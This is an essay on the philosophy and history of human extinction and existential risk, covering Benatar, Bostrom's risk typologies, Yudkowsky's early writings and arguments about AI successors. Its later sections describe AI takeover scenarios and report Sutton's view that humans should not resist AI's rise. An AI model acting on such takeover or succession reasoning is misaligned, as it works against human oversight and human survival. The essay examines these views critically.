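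The reply works less well if we can predict who will be miserable. Suppose the bad lives result from a genetic disease, and having those genes is part of what makes those people who they are. Then they never had a good chance of a happy life. Roberts also accepts that the populated planet, once it contains miserable people, is a worse outcome than the empty one, even though choosing it was permissible. If the same holds for the Earth, any long human future with some wretched lives would be a worse outcome than a painless extinction, unless the living lost enough from extinction to outweigh that misery. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to be neutral about humanity's survival, and Parfit had called a similar result the "absurd conclusion".

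McMahan acknowledges a serious problem with his own position. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction may be weaker than many people believe, but if it is strong, people may have a duty to have children far more often than most of them would accept. Even if individuals have a right to decide about their own reproduction however good the results of having children would be, that right would explain only why nobody may force them to have children, not whether they have a strong moral reason to do so.

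### Frick and the value of humanity

Johann Frick avoids this problem by separating the survival of humanity from the number of happy lives. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He thinks the right response to something with final value is to preserve it, and that this doesn't require producing as many people as possible. Someone who wants tigers to survive need not want as many tigers as possible. On this view, a couple who remain childless do not threaten humanity's survival, but humanity would be lost if everybody did the same.

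Frick defends neutrality about adding happy people to the world, partly because it fits ordinary practice. In an example he takes from Broome, officials deciding how much to spend on safer roads count the lives they expect to save and ignore the descendants those people will have. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that neutrality explains this, because officials ignore descendants with bad lives as well as those with good ones. They suggest that officials leave descendants out because nobody knows enough about such remote effects to include them. Officials do count effects on future people when the purpose is to improve those people's lives, as in genetic screening.

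Frick also answers what Broome calls the greediness objection. To escape the contradiction between outcomes A, B and C, a defender of neutrality can say that a world with an extra happy person is neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as a world without that person. But this kind of neutrality can cancel out real harms. If a policy makes existing people slightly worse off and also leads to the birth of someone happy, the combination might be neither better nor worse than doing nothing, even though the only effect that counted was a harm. Similarly, if the absence of later generations makes the futures with and without extinction incomparable, even eight billion deaths might not make the future with extinction worse. Frick needs to block that result because he believes extinction would be terrible.

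His view also depends on what humanity is. *‘Humanity’* (2024), a later paper by Finneron-Burns, argues that the concept is hard to define, and that whether and how we should prevent extinction often depends on what we value about humans. For example, keeping a few thousand people alive in a bunker would preserve what we value if that is the biological species, but may preserve very little of it if we value art, science and moral choice.

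Owen Clifton considers one candidate, the value of rational activity, in a 2025 paper. He starts from two common complaints about the utilitarian explanation. First, many people deny that we have a reason to create happy people. Second, a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia simply because it had more people or lasted longer, yet only losing the utopia would be terrible. Frick faces a version of the second complaint. If a bad regime could keep humanity going for a million years, he would have to say whether the value of humanity's survival outweighed the misery of living under that regime.

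Frick's answer also identifies no one whom extinction would wrong. If humanity has value of its own, people could have a duty to preserve it without owing that duty to anybody in particular. Jonas had already accepted that the duty is owed to no particular person, holding that it is owed to the idea of humanity. Frick's view conflicts with Scanlon's exclusion of impersonal values, so a contractualist who accepts it has to place the duty outside contractualism.

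### Benatar's case for extinction

David Benatar thinks that extinction would be an improvement. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he compares existing with never existing:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

Benatar argues that a person who exists has both pleasure, which is good, and pain, which is bad. If that person had never existed, the absence of pain would be good, but the absence of pleasure would not be bad. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. He supports the claim about absent pain by pointing out that we have a duty not to create miserable people, and the claim about absent pleasure by pointing out that we have no duty to create happy ones. Few people mourn the lack of happy inhabitants on Mars, but they would be sorry to learn that it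 was full of people in agony.

Benatar argues separately that "even the best lives are very bad", as Häyry quotes him. He thinks people overlook much of the frustration, discomfort and illness in their own lives because they are biased towards optimism.

Benatar distinguishes killing-extinction, in which humans die early, from dying-extinction, in which they stop having children and live out their lives. He defends only the second, so his view doesn't imply that anyone should kill people. He accepts that the last people might suffer without a younger generation, but argues that some generation has to be last and that ending sooner would spare all the generations in between.

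One reply to Benatar is that his table judges pain and pleasure by different standards. If the absence of pain is good even though nobody exists to enjoy it, then the absence of pleasure should be bad even though nobody exists to miss it. If the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it, then the absence of pain is not good, for the same reason. Either way, the advantage of never existing disappears. Benatar answers that only his version explains our judgements about procreation and empty planets. But Roberts's loss distinction thesis explains the same judgements without making a happy person's birth a harm, and so does the simpler thought that people have a right to decide whether to become parents.

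The table also implies that a long, blissful life containing a single pinprick is worse than no life at all, which many philosophers take as a reason to reject it. Benatar accepts that such a life would be slightly worse than none, but adds that no real life is like that. His claim that people's lives are very bad is harder to refute, because he attributes their satisfaction to bias. But evidence that people are somewhat too optimistic doesn't show that he is right. Roberts calls it highly implausible that the birth of her happy third child would have made the world worse.

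Häyry reaches an anti-natalist conclusion without claiming that every life is bad. He starts from Parfit's view that we can benefit remote descendants by being a necessary condition of their existence. If so, Häyry reasons, we can also harm them. He imagines careful parents whose children have excellent lives but whose family line, many generations later, includes someone whose life is not worth living. He thinks this will happen in every family line given enough time, and that parents should foresee it. If it is also wrong to sacrifice a few people for the benefit of many, it is wrong to have children. Häyry does not defend this conclusion as his own, but wants to show that it follows from Parfit's view if just two premises are added.

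Both premises are open to doubt. Many family lines die out within a few generations, and medicine might eventually prevent the worst lives. The ban on sacrificing the few would also rule out building a motorway, because somebody will certainly die on it. Most people accept the motorway because everyone who uses it has a good chance of benefiting. Roberts's argument about the distant planet applies the same reasoning to future people, but as noted there, some of them may never have had a good chance.

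### Three cases compared

The following table applies these positions to three ways of going extinct. In the first, everyone dies suddenly and painlessly; in the second, somebody sterilises the whole population against its will; and in the third, everyone freely decides not to have children. Several entries, especially those for Scheffler and Lenman, are inferences from their arguments. The first column assumes that even a painless death harms the person who dies. The ancient philosopher Epicurus denied this, and a follower who also held an equivalence view would find nothing bad in sudden, painless extinction.

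| Position | Universal sudden death | Universal sterility | Voluntary childlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narveson; Roberts | Bad because everyone loses the rest of their life | Bad only for its effects on people who exist | Not bad in itself |
| Finneron-Burns | Wrongs everyone it kills | Wrongs the people sterilised | Wrongs nobody if it has no involuntary effects on anyone |
| Scheffler | Ends lives and the projects that depended on successors | Takes much of the value from the lives that remain | Could take away the same value, though by choice |
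| Lenman | Bad for the living; the date makes no impersonal difference | Bad for a generation that wants successors | Little or no loss if people no longer want successors |
| Kaczmarek and Beard on the past | Wrongs the dead as well as the living, if somebody causes it | Wrongs the dead as well as the living | Wrongs the dead |
| Beard and Kaczmarek on possible people | May also wrong people who never live | May also wrong people who never live | May wrong people who never live, but parents' claims can take priority |
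| McMahan | Among the worst possible outcomes | Among the worst possible outcomes | Among the worst possible outcomes, with a possible duty to have children |
| Frick | The deaths, plus the loss of humanity | The harm to the living, plus the loss of humanity | The loss of humanity, though it wrongs nobody |
| Total view, if future lives would be good | The deaths, plus a far larger loss of future happiness | Nearly as bad as sudden death | Nearly as bad as sudden death |
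| Benatar | A wrongful way to reach a better state | A wrongful way to reach a better state | The right way to reach a better state |

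## From ending ageing to avoiding extinction: the idea of existential risk, 1988–2002

The philosophers who argued over Glover's pill were mostly thinking about people who might never be born. The term "existential risk" came from a different group, who worried more about the deaths of people already alive, including their own. In 1988, Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in California, and its readers came to call themselves extropians. They were a branch of transhumanism, a movement that wants people to use technology to overcome human biological limits.

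The extropians saw death from old age as the great preventable loss. In *The Extropian Principles* (1998), More rejected "the inevitability of aging and death" and called for science to speed the change from human to posthuman, the transhumanist term for beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than ours. He described humanity as "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". He favoured developing powerful technologies carefully but disapproved of timidity. None of his seven principles is about avoiding extinction.

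If technology can end ageing, everyone who dies while it is being developed is a victim of the delay. An extropian could therefore fear slow progress as much as other people feared the technology.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Many extropians expected the decisive technology to be a mind cleverer than any human. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event the Singularity. In November 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 17-year-old American, announced a web page on the subject that included an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

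By 2000, he was also writing about extinction. *The Plan to Singularity*, his proposal that year for building an artificial intelligence (AI) that would redesign itself until it surpassed humans, defined failure as any event that "sterilizes Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System". A war that killed billions would count as "at least a partial failure". Like Parfit, he put extinction in a different class from the deaths of most people, but his reason was that it would permanently prevent the creation of a superior intelligence.

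He thought nanotechnology, which would build machines from individual atoms, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, because it would lead to a short and devastating war. He believed AI had to come first, so he set a target of 2010 for it, though he preferred 2005.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) gives his reasons more fully. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he was working to stop all of it, along with poverty, cruelty and old age. He also argued that speed was humanity's best chance of survival:

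1. If humanity lasts long enough, somebody will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence can have a conscience, and a weapon can't.
3. It is therefore safer for the superintelligence to come first.
4. Delay would leave the same two options in place, while many people now living died of old age.

He added that bans would push the research into secret projects run by rogue states or terrorists. On these premises, moving quickly would help both to save the living and to avoid extinction.

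The two wishes conflict if haste makes the AI itself more dangerous. If a superintelligence would end death, delaying it by a year would mean about 55 million more deaths, at 150,000 a day. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so a 0.9 per cent chance of killing everybody equates to about 55 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only the living should therefore accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.9 percentage points. Yudkowsky did not need this calculation in 2000, because he thought delay would increase the risk.

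He later became less sure of his second premise. In the surviving text of the *Principles*, a revision from April 2001, he recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness or love to humans. He had also begun to write about "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose designers deliberately give it benevolent goals. If benevolence has to be designed, a careless team could build a superintelligence that destroys humanity.

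Yet the same revision still recommends speed. It also discusses what he called the "Shiva-Singularity", in which any superintelligence would certainly exterminate humanity. He thought creating one might still be a goal everyone could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. In 2001 he most wanted intelligence to survive, whether or not it was human.

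In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he asked why he had not said "Stop" in 2001, when he had already noticed the problem of Friendly AI. He suspected that he had not wanted to lose momentum, and had wanted even less to admit that he wasn't ready to start programming. Above all, he wrote, he had not realised "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me".

These documents show a gradual shift from saving lives to saving the species. The plan of 2000 gives extinction as a reason to hurry. By 2001 he treats badly designed AI as a danger in its own right, but it is only in the retrospective that he treats it as a reason he should have stopped.

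### Leslie and the doomsday argument

The philosopher John Leslie, who worked in Canada, came to the subject from cosmology. His book *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996) surveyed threats such as nuclear war, disease, asteroids, nanotechnology and physics experiments, and included a chapter on whether extinction would matter. Sagan and Schell had each written about one danger, whereas Leslie treated extinction as an outcome with many possible causes and an overall probability that one could try to estimate.

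He gave a prominent place to the doomsday argument, which he credited to the astrophysicist Brandon Carter. It assumes that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that humanity will either die out soon, after a total of 200 billion births, or last a very long time and reach 200 trillion. If the total is *N*, your chance of having any particular place in the order of births is 1/*N*. Your actual place, near the 100 billionth, is therefore a thousand times as likely if humanity dies out soon.

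By Bayes's rule, this evidence multiplies the odds of early extinction by a thousand. If you had given it a probability of 1 per cent based on the known dangers, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91 per cent.

The argument cannot produce a probability without a starting estimate, so Leslie also needed his survey of the dangers. He put the overall chance that humanity would die out within five centuries at about 30 per cent.

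The doomsday argument remains highly controversial. One difficulty is deciding who belongs in the set from which you are supposedly a random draw. If altered descendants don't belong in it, a small total number of humans might mean only that humans will turn into something else, and the argument would give no reason to expect anyone to die. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) accepts that the reasoning may be sound in theory but says that our situation doesn't meet all the conditions for applying it. Without the argument, Leslie's estimate rests on his judgement of the separate threats, several of which had no track record.

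### Joy's call to give up some research

In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism or tiny machine that reproduces can spread from a single release. Joy also pointed out that a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large facilities, while the new technologies might require little more than knowledge. He cited John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 per cent.

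Joy proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research. He worked in the industry himself, so technologists could not easily dismiss him as someone who disliked machines.

Yudkowsky had already opposed bans of this kind. He worried about secret projects, and he thought that a law against nanotechnology would make it easier to pass laws against AI and that researchers could not know which technology would be necessary for safety. Relinquishment works only if nearly everybody complies, and violations are hard to detect because the technology doesn't need large plants, which is also what frightened Joy. But this objection doesn't show that developing the technology quickly is safe. If bans fail and the technology is as dangerous as Joy believed, disaster is likely.

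### One death and the end of everyone

Nick Bostrom knew both circles. He helped write a transhumanist guide in 1999, and in April 2001 he presented an early version of *Existential Risks* to a meeting of the Foresight Institute, an organisation for people interested in nanotechnology. In the published paper, he cites Yudkowsky on Friendly AI and thanks Leslie and Joy.

Bostrom describes the size of a risk by its scope, its intensity and its probability. Scope is the number of people at risk, and intensity is how badly each of them would suffer. The first two give a grid, to which he supplies these examples:

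| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | The theft of your car | Your death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways of living with it. A terminal harm destroys its targets or cripples them for good, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they hoped for. Bostrom's personal examples include death, severe brain damage and a lifetime in prison. Down the right-hand column, the kind of loss stays the same while the number of people increases. A transhumanist who hated death because it cuts off everything a person might have become could see extinction as the same loss on the scale of humankind.

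The definition's wording follows from the grid. An existential risk is one in which a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second outcome corresponds to the life sentence, because in this scheme a humanity trapped for ever under a regime that forbids all progress is like a healthy prisoner who will never be released.

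The third dimension, probability, is subjective, because people have to act on what they know. Bostrom therefore calls the first atomic test the first existential risk that people created. We now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the physicists weren't certain of that at the time.

The grid has offended some readers. Bostrom writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls this callous and argues that genocide belongs in the grid's highest category because its perpetrators want to remake the human condition permanently. It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the kinds of collapse that others now fear.

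This criticism is partly mistaken. Bostrom places genocide in the terminal column, and he says that calling a global disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. Most genocides have not threatened the existence of all humans. But he offers no evidence for his claim that the great disasters of history "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". And when he says that humanity can recover, he means that its population and prospects can recover. The languages and ways of life of an annihilated people do not come back. Knutzen and Bennett regretted the same sort of loss in the case of the whole species.

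### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorts existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

Bangs are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that wipe out intelligent life. Bostrom ranks them very roughly by probability and puts the malicious release of self-copying nanomachines first, ahead of nuclear war. A badly programmed superintelligence is fourth. If told to solve a mathematical problem, it might kill the person who asked by turning all the matter in the solar system into a computer.

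In a crunch, people survive but can never develop into posthumans. Civilisation might collapse after using up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild it. Haldane had feared much the same thing. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

A shriek is a posthuman future that achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In Bostrom's example, a person's mind is copied into a computer. The copy improves itself until it is far more intelligent than everyone else, prevents others from doing the same and arranges the world to suit its own tastes.

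Whimpers are slower disasters in which a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses the things we value. Bostrom imagined digital minds that can copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources. Those that spend some of their resources on play or other unproductive pleasures reproduce more slowly, so minds that only work come to outnumber them, and these may not even be conscious. He thought only an authority able to coordinate the whole civilisation could stop this, for example by taxing the minds that only work.

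Only bangs, the first class, require anyone to die. The other three classes depend on a judgement about which futures are good, and for crunches that judgement is specifically transhumanist. If people never became posthuman because the technology proved too difficult, Bostrom would count that as an existential disaster, even if they lived contentedly for as long as the Earth allowed. Someone could share Schell's fear of extinction and still disagree. Whether successors would count as survival is a separate dispute. Bangs involve a judgement too, because extinction would not be a disaster if, as Schopenhauer thought, not existing were better than being alive. Bostrom acknowledges that his list assumes being alive is no worse.

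### Why ordinary caution fails

Bostrom gives several reasons for treating existential risks as a separate category. One is that people usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, as engineers do when they study a fallen bridge and build the next one differently, but nobody could learn from an existential disaster this way. People therefore have to foresee each danger and pay for prevention before anything has happened.

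We can still learn about some existential risks from experience. As Bostrom says in a note, small asteroids hit the Earth often enough to help us estimate the chance of a large impact. Governments have also learned something from near-misses with nuclear weapons. Trial and error fails most completely for new technologies, where there may be no milder disaster to learn from.

A related reason is that neither evolution nor culture has prepared us for extinction. Our fears and institutions developed in response to predators, hostile neighbours, epidemics and wars, all of which left survivors. We may therefore find it hard to take extinction as seriously as we should, though this is not evidence of how large the risk is.

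Reducing the risk is also a global public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they help to pay. Suppose a programme would cost $10 billion and bring benefits worth $60 billion worldwide. A country that receives 5 per cent of those benefits gains $3 billion, so paying for the whole programme would not be in its own interest, even though the world would gain a net $50 billion.

Finally, all later generations also have a stake, but they cannot vote or pay. Bostrom writes that how much this adds to the loss depends on whether and how much we discount future benefits. The first three reasons, such as the difficulty of learning from extinction, would still apply if only living people counted.

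Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb, maxipok, which gives priority to avoiding existential disaster, and favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He also argues that states must be ready to use force as a last resort. In his example, a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, and others will soon be able to make destructive copies of it. If a country cannot be persuaded to regulate the technology, he thinks attacking it would be justified even before it has used any violence.

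The argument against trial and error leads Bostrom to accept preemptive attacks, since waiting for proof might mean waiting until everyone was dead. But a government that attacks to prevent an unprecedented disaster may never find out whether its forecast was right. Bostrom's example, which involves a machine nobody has yet built, assumes that the danger is nearly certain, and real governments would seldom know that much.

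### "Lower than 25%"

Bostrom wrote that in his subjective opinion it "would be misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He did not calculate this figure or specify the period it covered, and he ranked the dangers without giving each a probability.

Bostrom also considered the indirect evidence that we see no sign of other civilisations in space. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy must therefore be extremely improbable. If that step is behind us, for example in the origin of life, we may be past the worst, but if it is ahead, most civilisations like ours fail. Bostrom thought what we know of evolution was compatible with the step being behind us, so he could infer little about the odds from the absence of other civilisations. He added that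 finding traces of independent life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

Bostrom's estimate of 25 per cent is not comparable with Leslie's 30 per cent, because Leslie was estimating the chance of extinction within five centuries, while Bostrom included shrieks and whimpers, which people or their successors might survive. His argument depends little on the number. He said so much was at stake that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were about 1 per cent.

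### Where ageing belongs

Ageing threatens everyone on Earth and kills those it affects, so it is global and terminal on the 2002 grid. That puts it in the same cell as existential risks, although humanity has always lived with it. The written definition excludes ageing because new generations replace the people who die.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, reports that this case prompted Bostrom to expand the grid between 2002 and 2008. The newer version adds a level of scope, "transgenerational", for harms that affect everyone now alive and all future generations. Torres thinks it still confuses how many people a harm affects at one time with how many generations it affects. Ageing kills every member of the population but the population survives, whereas a runaway greenhouse effect would kill every member and end the population too.

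That fixes the grid, but Bostrom had raised a harder problem in the 2002 paper. Many people want to live to see a posthuman future. If a good future has to include as many as possible of those alive today, a smooth transition eighty years from now would come too late for almost all of them, unless someone had preserved them, and so would be a shriek by his definitions. In a note he gives the same figure as Yudkowsky, 150,000 deaths a day, and says that on this view these deaths would be part of an existential disaster already under way.

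Bostrom declined to say whether the view was correct. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to run some extra risk of extinction to arrive sooner. But someone who cares only that a good future comes about, and not who lives in it, would readily accept an eighty-year delay to make the transition safer.

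## What would have to survive: humans, successors or a good future

In 2002, Bostrom left open whether a good future had to include the people now alive. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy* in 2013, he took the position that it didn't have to include human beings at all. By "humanity" he meant Earth-originating intelligent life, because he saw no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value".

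Biologists often treat two populations as separate species if they cannot interbreed. A rearrangement of chromosomes might one day leave people unable to have children with anyone like us, but otherwise unchanged. If they still told jokes, fell in love and studied physics, it would be odd to call their arrival a disaster.

### Technological maturity

The 2013 definition of existential risk adds two conditions to the 2002 definition. Extinction must be premature, and any lost potential must be for "desirable future development". Because nothing lasts for ever, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, counts extinction as an existential catastrophe only if it comes before the heat death of the universe or before humanity has fully realised its potential for creating value. If the last intelligent beings died after achieving everything worth achieving, he would not call it a catastrophe.

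Bostrom replaced his 2002 categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four classes based on technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest levels feasible.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses without recovering, levels off or keeps collapsing.
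- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally flawed and that nobody can put right.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

The name of the first class is misleading. Since Bostrom's "humanity" includes successors, they have to die out too.

Maturity is a measure of a civilisation's power, which it could use to cure every disease or to run a tyranny that no one would ever escape. Bostrom builds his scheme around maturity because he thinks humanity cannot realise its full potential without advanced technology, and in the FAQ he accepts that a permanent failure to develop such technology would be an existential catastrophe. Torres objected in 2015 that an anarcho-primitivist would say people fulfil their potential by returning to hunting and gathering, and that no fact could settle the disagreement.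 That is true, but anyone who counts a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe also has to judge which futures are desirable.

### Three ways to be replaced

In Salon (2023), Torres calls the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* "terminal extinction", which is what human extinction ordinarily means. If our species also leaves no successors, Torres calls it "final extinction". In each of the following cases, humans go extinct but something intelligent remains, so the extinction is not final. Bostrom would call some of these cases existential catastrophes, but not others.

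| Case | Human extinction? | Existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans gradually change into another species | Yes | No, provided their descendants' lives are not far worse than ours |
| Machines kill all humans and build a flourishing, conscious civilisation | Yes | No, provided that civilisation achieves most of what humanity could have achieved |
| Machines replace humans and nothing is conscious | Yes | Yes, provided a future without consciousness has little or no value |

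If humans evolved gradually into another species, no parent would have a child of a different species, so nobody could name the day humans died out. Torres imagines a descendant species, *Gedanken experimentus*, that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are, and calls this the "Problem of Good Extinction". It is a problem for anyone who defines existential risk as the risk of losing *Homo sapiens*, because they would have to count an improvement as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem. But gradual change need not be an improvement, as Wells illustrated with the Eloi and Morlocks. Jonas would have asked whether the new species was still capable of moral responsibility, as well as whether it was happy.

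Torres also describes a "Problem of Bad Extinction", which does count against Bostrom's definition. In this scenario, someone copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The mind makes many copies of itself, which soon become far more intelligent than humans, kill everybody, settle the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life has not ended, and its potential is intact. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) writes that on such a definition the killing would be "more like genocide than omnicide" (the murder of everyone).

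Bostrom could still say that the killing was monstrous. He defines existential catastrophe by its effect on the long-run future, so an act can be a terrible wrong without being an existential catastrophe. But maxipok, his rule of giving priority to avoiding such catastrophes, would then give no special priority to preventing the murder of eight billion people. He might answer that machines willing to murder everyone would probably not build a good civilisation. That is a sensible assumption in practice, but this case stipulates that the civilisation flourishes.

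In 2015, Torres suggested defining an existential catastrophe by what happens to "our current population or any future population that we care about". This definition gives the answer most people want in both cases, but two people who care about different successors will disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom classes a future of machines without consciousness as a kind of flawed realisation. The machines might be immensely rich and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. Torres calls cases like this "normative extinction", in which we have successors but they lack something they ought to have.

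This verdict assumes that value depends on consciousness, but some reasons for regretting extinction do not obviously require it. If the unconscious machines completed physics, a person who shares Knutzen's concern for unfinished business would have to decide whether a theory that nobody understands finishes the work. The theory would not finish it if the point of science is for someone to understand nature.

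There is also no agreed test for consciousness in machines. A human watching the takeover would see the deaths, but might be unable to tell whether the machines' civilisation was flourishing or had no conscious members. Without knowing that, they could not tell whether the deaths amounted to an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

### The case for making way

Some people think that humans should accept being replaced, or even arrange it. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler, 2024) traces the suggestion to the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described intelligent machines as our offspring. He expected them to work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while we, like aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember nearly everything about us.

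Comparing successors to children is attractive because parents don't usually resent being outlived by their children. But children don't normally replace everyone else's children, as machine successors might. If all the successors are machines, parents who wanted human grandchildren will have none, and they may never have agreed to the change.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, is the best-known recent advocate of accepting succession. Sutton, in *The future of AI*, calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urges people to embrace it with courage and pride. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports the four premises that he gave that September:

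1. The world has no consensus.
2. People will eventually create true intelligence.
3. It will surpass present human intelligence.
4. Power flows naturally to the most intelligent agents.

If true, these premises support the prediction that machines will end up with most of the power, but they don't show that this would be good. Even the prediction is uncertain, because although humans dominate chimpanzees largely through intelligence, the cleverest humans rarely govern the rest. Treating succession as a step in the universe's development also recalls the older belief, which Moynihan describes, that nature is morally ordered and will preserve what is valuable. Without that belief, we need some other reason to expect the next step to be an improvement.

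According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argues on moral grounds that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise. The first claim is plausible if such systems have interests of their own. But it gives them a right to decent treatment, which people can respect without giving up their own place in the world.

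A more cautious version of the idea is that only some successors would deserve to take over. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella interviewed Sutton for a series on how people should define and create a "worthy successor". Anyone who accepts that some successors would be unworthy has a reason to slow down until they can tell which ones are worthy.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with much better lives than ours. Shiller reasons that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. He thinks we may soon be able to design artificial creatures with any physical and psychological traits we like, including ones that would give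 them such lives.

Much depends on whether replacing humans with machines would really do little harm. Violent replacement plainly would do great harm, so the harm could be small only if replacement came about through something like universal childlessness. Scheffler thinks that people who knew they were the last generation would lose much of what gives their lives value. They would lose less if they saw the machines as continuing their work, as Moravec hoped, than if they saw them as strangers.

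### Would successors be worth having?

In 2001, Yudkowsky was prepared to see humanity give way to something better. In his 2009 essay "Value Is Fragile", he made the main argument against assuming that whatever replaced humanity would be better. He argued that a future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail, because those values have many parts and leaving out just one can ruin the result.

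One of Yudkowsky's examples is boredom. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might work out the single best experience and spend the whole future replaying it. Another mind, which valued discovery but not consciousness, could fill the universe with machines that make real discoveries that no one enjoys. Yudkowsky doesn't object to such minds for being nonhuman, and he allows that values can change for the better. But he thinks people can recognise an improvement only by standards they already have, and a machine will not have those standards unless someone puts them there.

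This conflicts with Sutton's view of how to build AI. Sutton told Patel, a podcaster, that large language models, which learn from human writing, are about "mimicking people", while reinforcement learning is about understanding the world. He expects future AI to learn mostly from its own experience. If he is right, these AI successors may inherit less from us than a machine trained on human writing would, which makes Yudkowsky's worry more pressing.

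But Yudkowsky's examples show only that value can be fragile, not how often a partial match would fail. Most people find much to admire in societies with values unlike their own. A successor whose values differed from ours no more than those societies' values do would not create an empty universe. Yudkowsky would reply that those societies all consist of humans, whose brains are very similar, so they are weak evidence about machines. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

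Bostrom had reached a similar worry by thinking about evolution. The 2002 paper described digital minds that abandon play because those that only work reproduce faster. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he argued more fully that evolution favours whatever reproduces, though people tend to assume that it leads towards things we value because it produced us. In our ancestors, what reproduced happened to include some traits that we are glad to have. Humour, music and dancing may have spread partly because they were hard to fake, and so advertised a healthy brain or body to mates and allies. Digital minds might be able to prove their quality more easily, for example by letting an auditor inspect them, and would then gain nothing by singing.

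Consciousness could disappear in the same way. A digital mind might save money by handing over its mental tasks, one after another, to standard modules that do them more efficiently. The result may be a very productive network of modules in which no one experiences anything. This could happen without anyone choosing or wanting it, because minds that refused to economise would lose out to those that did.

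As in 2002, Bostrom saw central coordination as the only remedy. Sutton wants people to avoid central control and rely on decentralised cooperation, because of the dangers of concentrated power. Those dangers are real, as Jaspers would have agreed. But on Bostrom's account, decentralised competition among minds that can copy themselves might remove everything of value. Anyone who wants worthwhile successors therefore has to explain how to restrain that competition without creating a permanent tyranny. Neither Moravec's comparison with children nor Sutton's four premises provides that explanation.

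### Do present humans have a claim to stay?

Even a superb successor might have no right to take our place. One reason is that people now alive have a claim not to be killed. This claim doesn't depend on their belonging to *Homo sapiens* or on what happens after their deaths, and a person-affecting theorist can accept it too. It rules out a violent takeover but permits a replacement that everyone freely agrees to.

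The claim that the human species itself must survive would rule out more outcomes, and it is harder to defend. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity would be extinct if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. She recognises that she needs to explain why bodies matter, and borrows an explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Who composes the music may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

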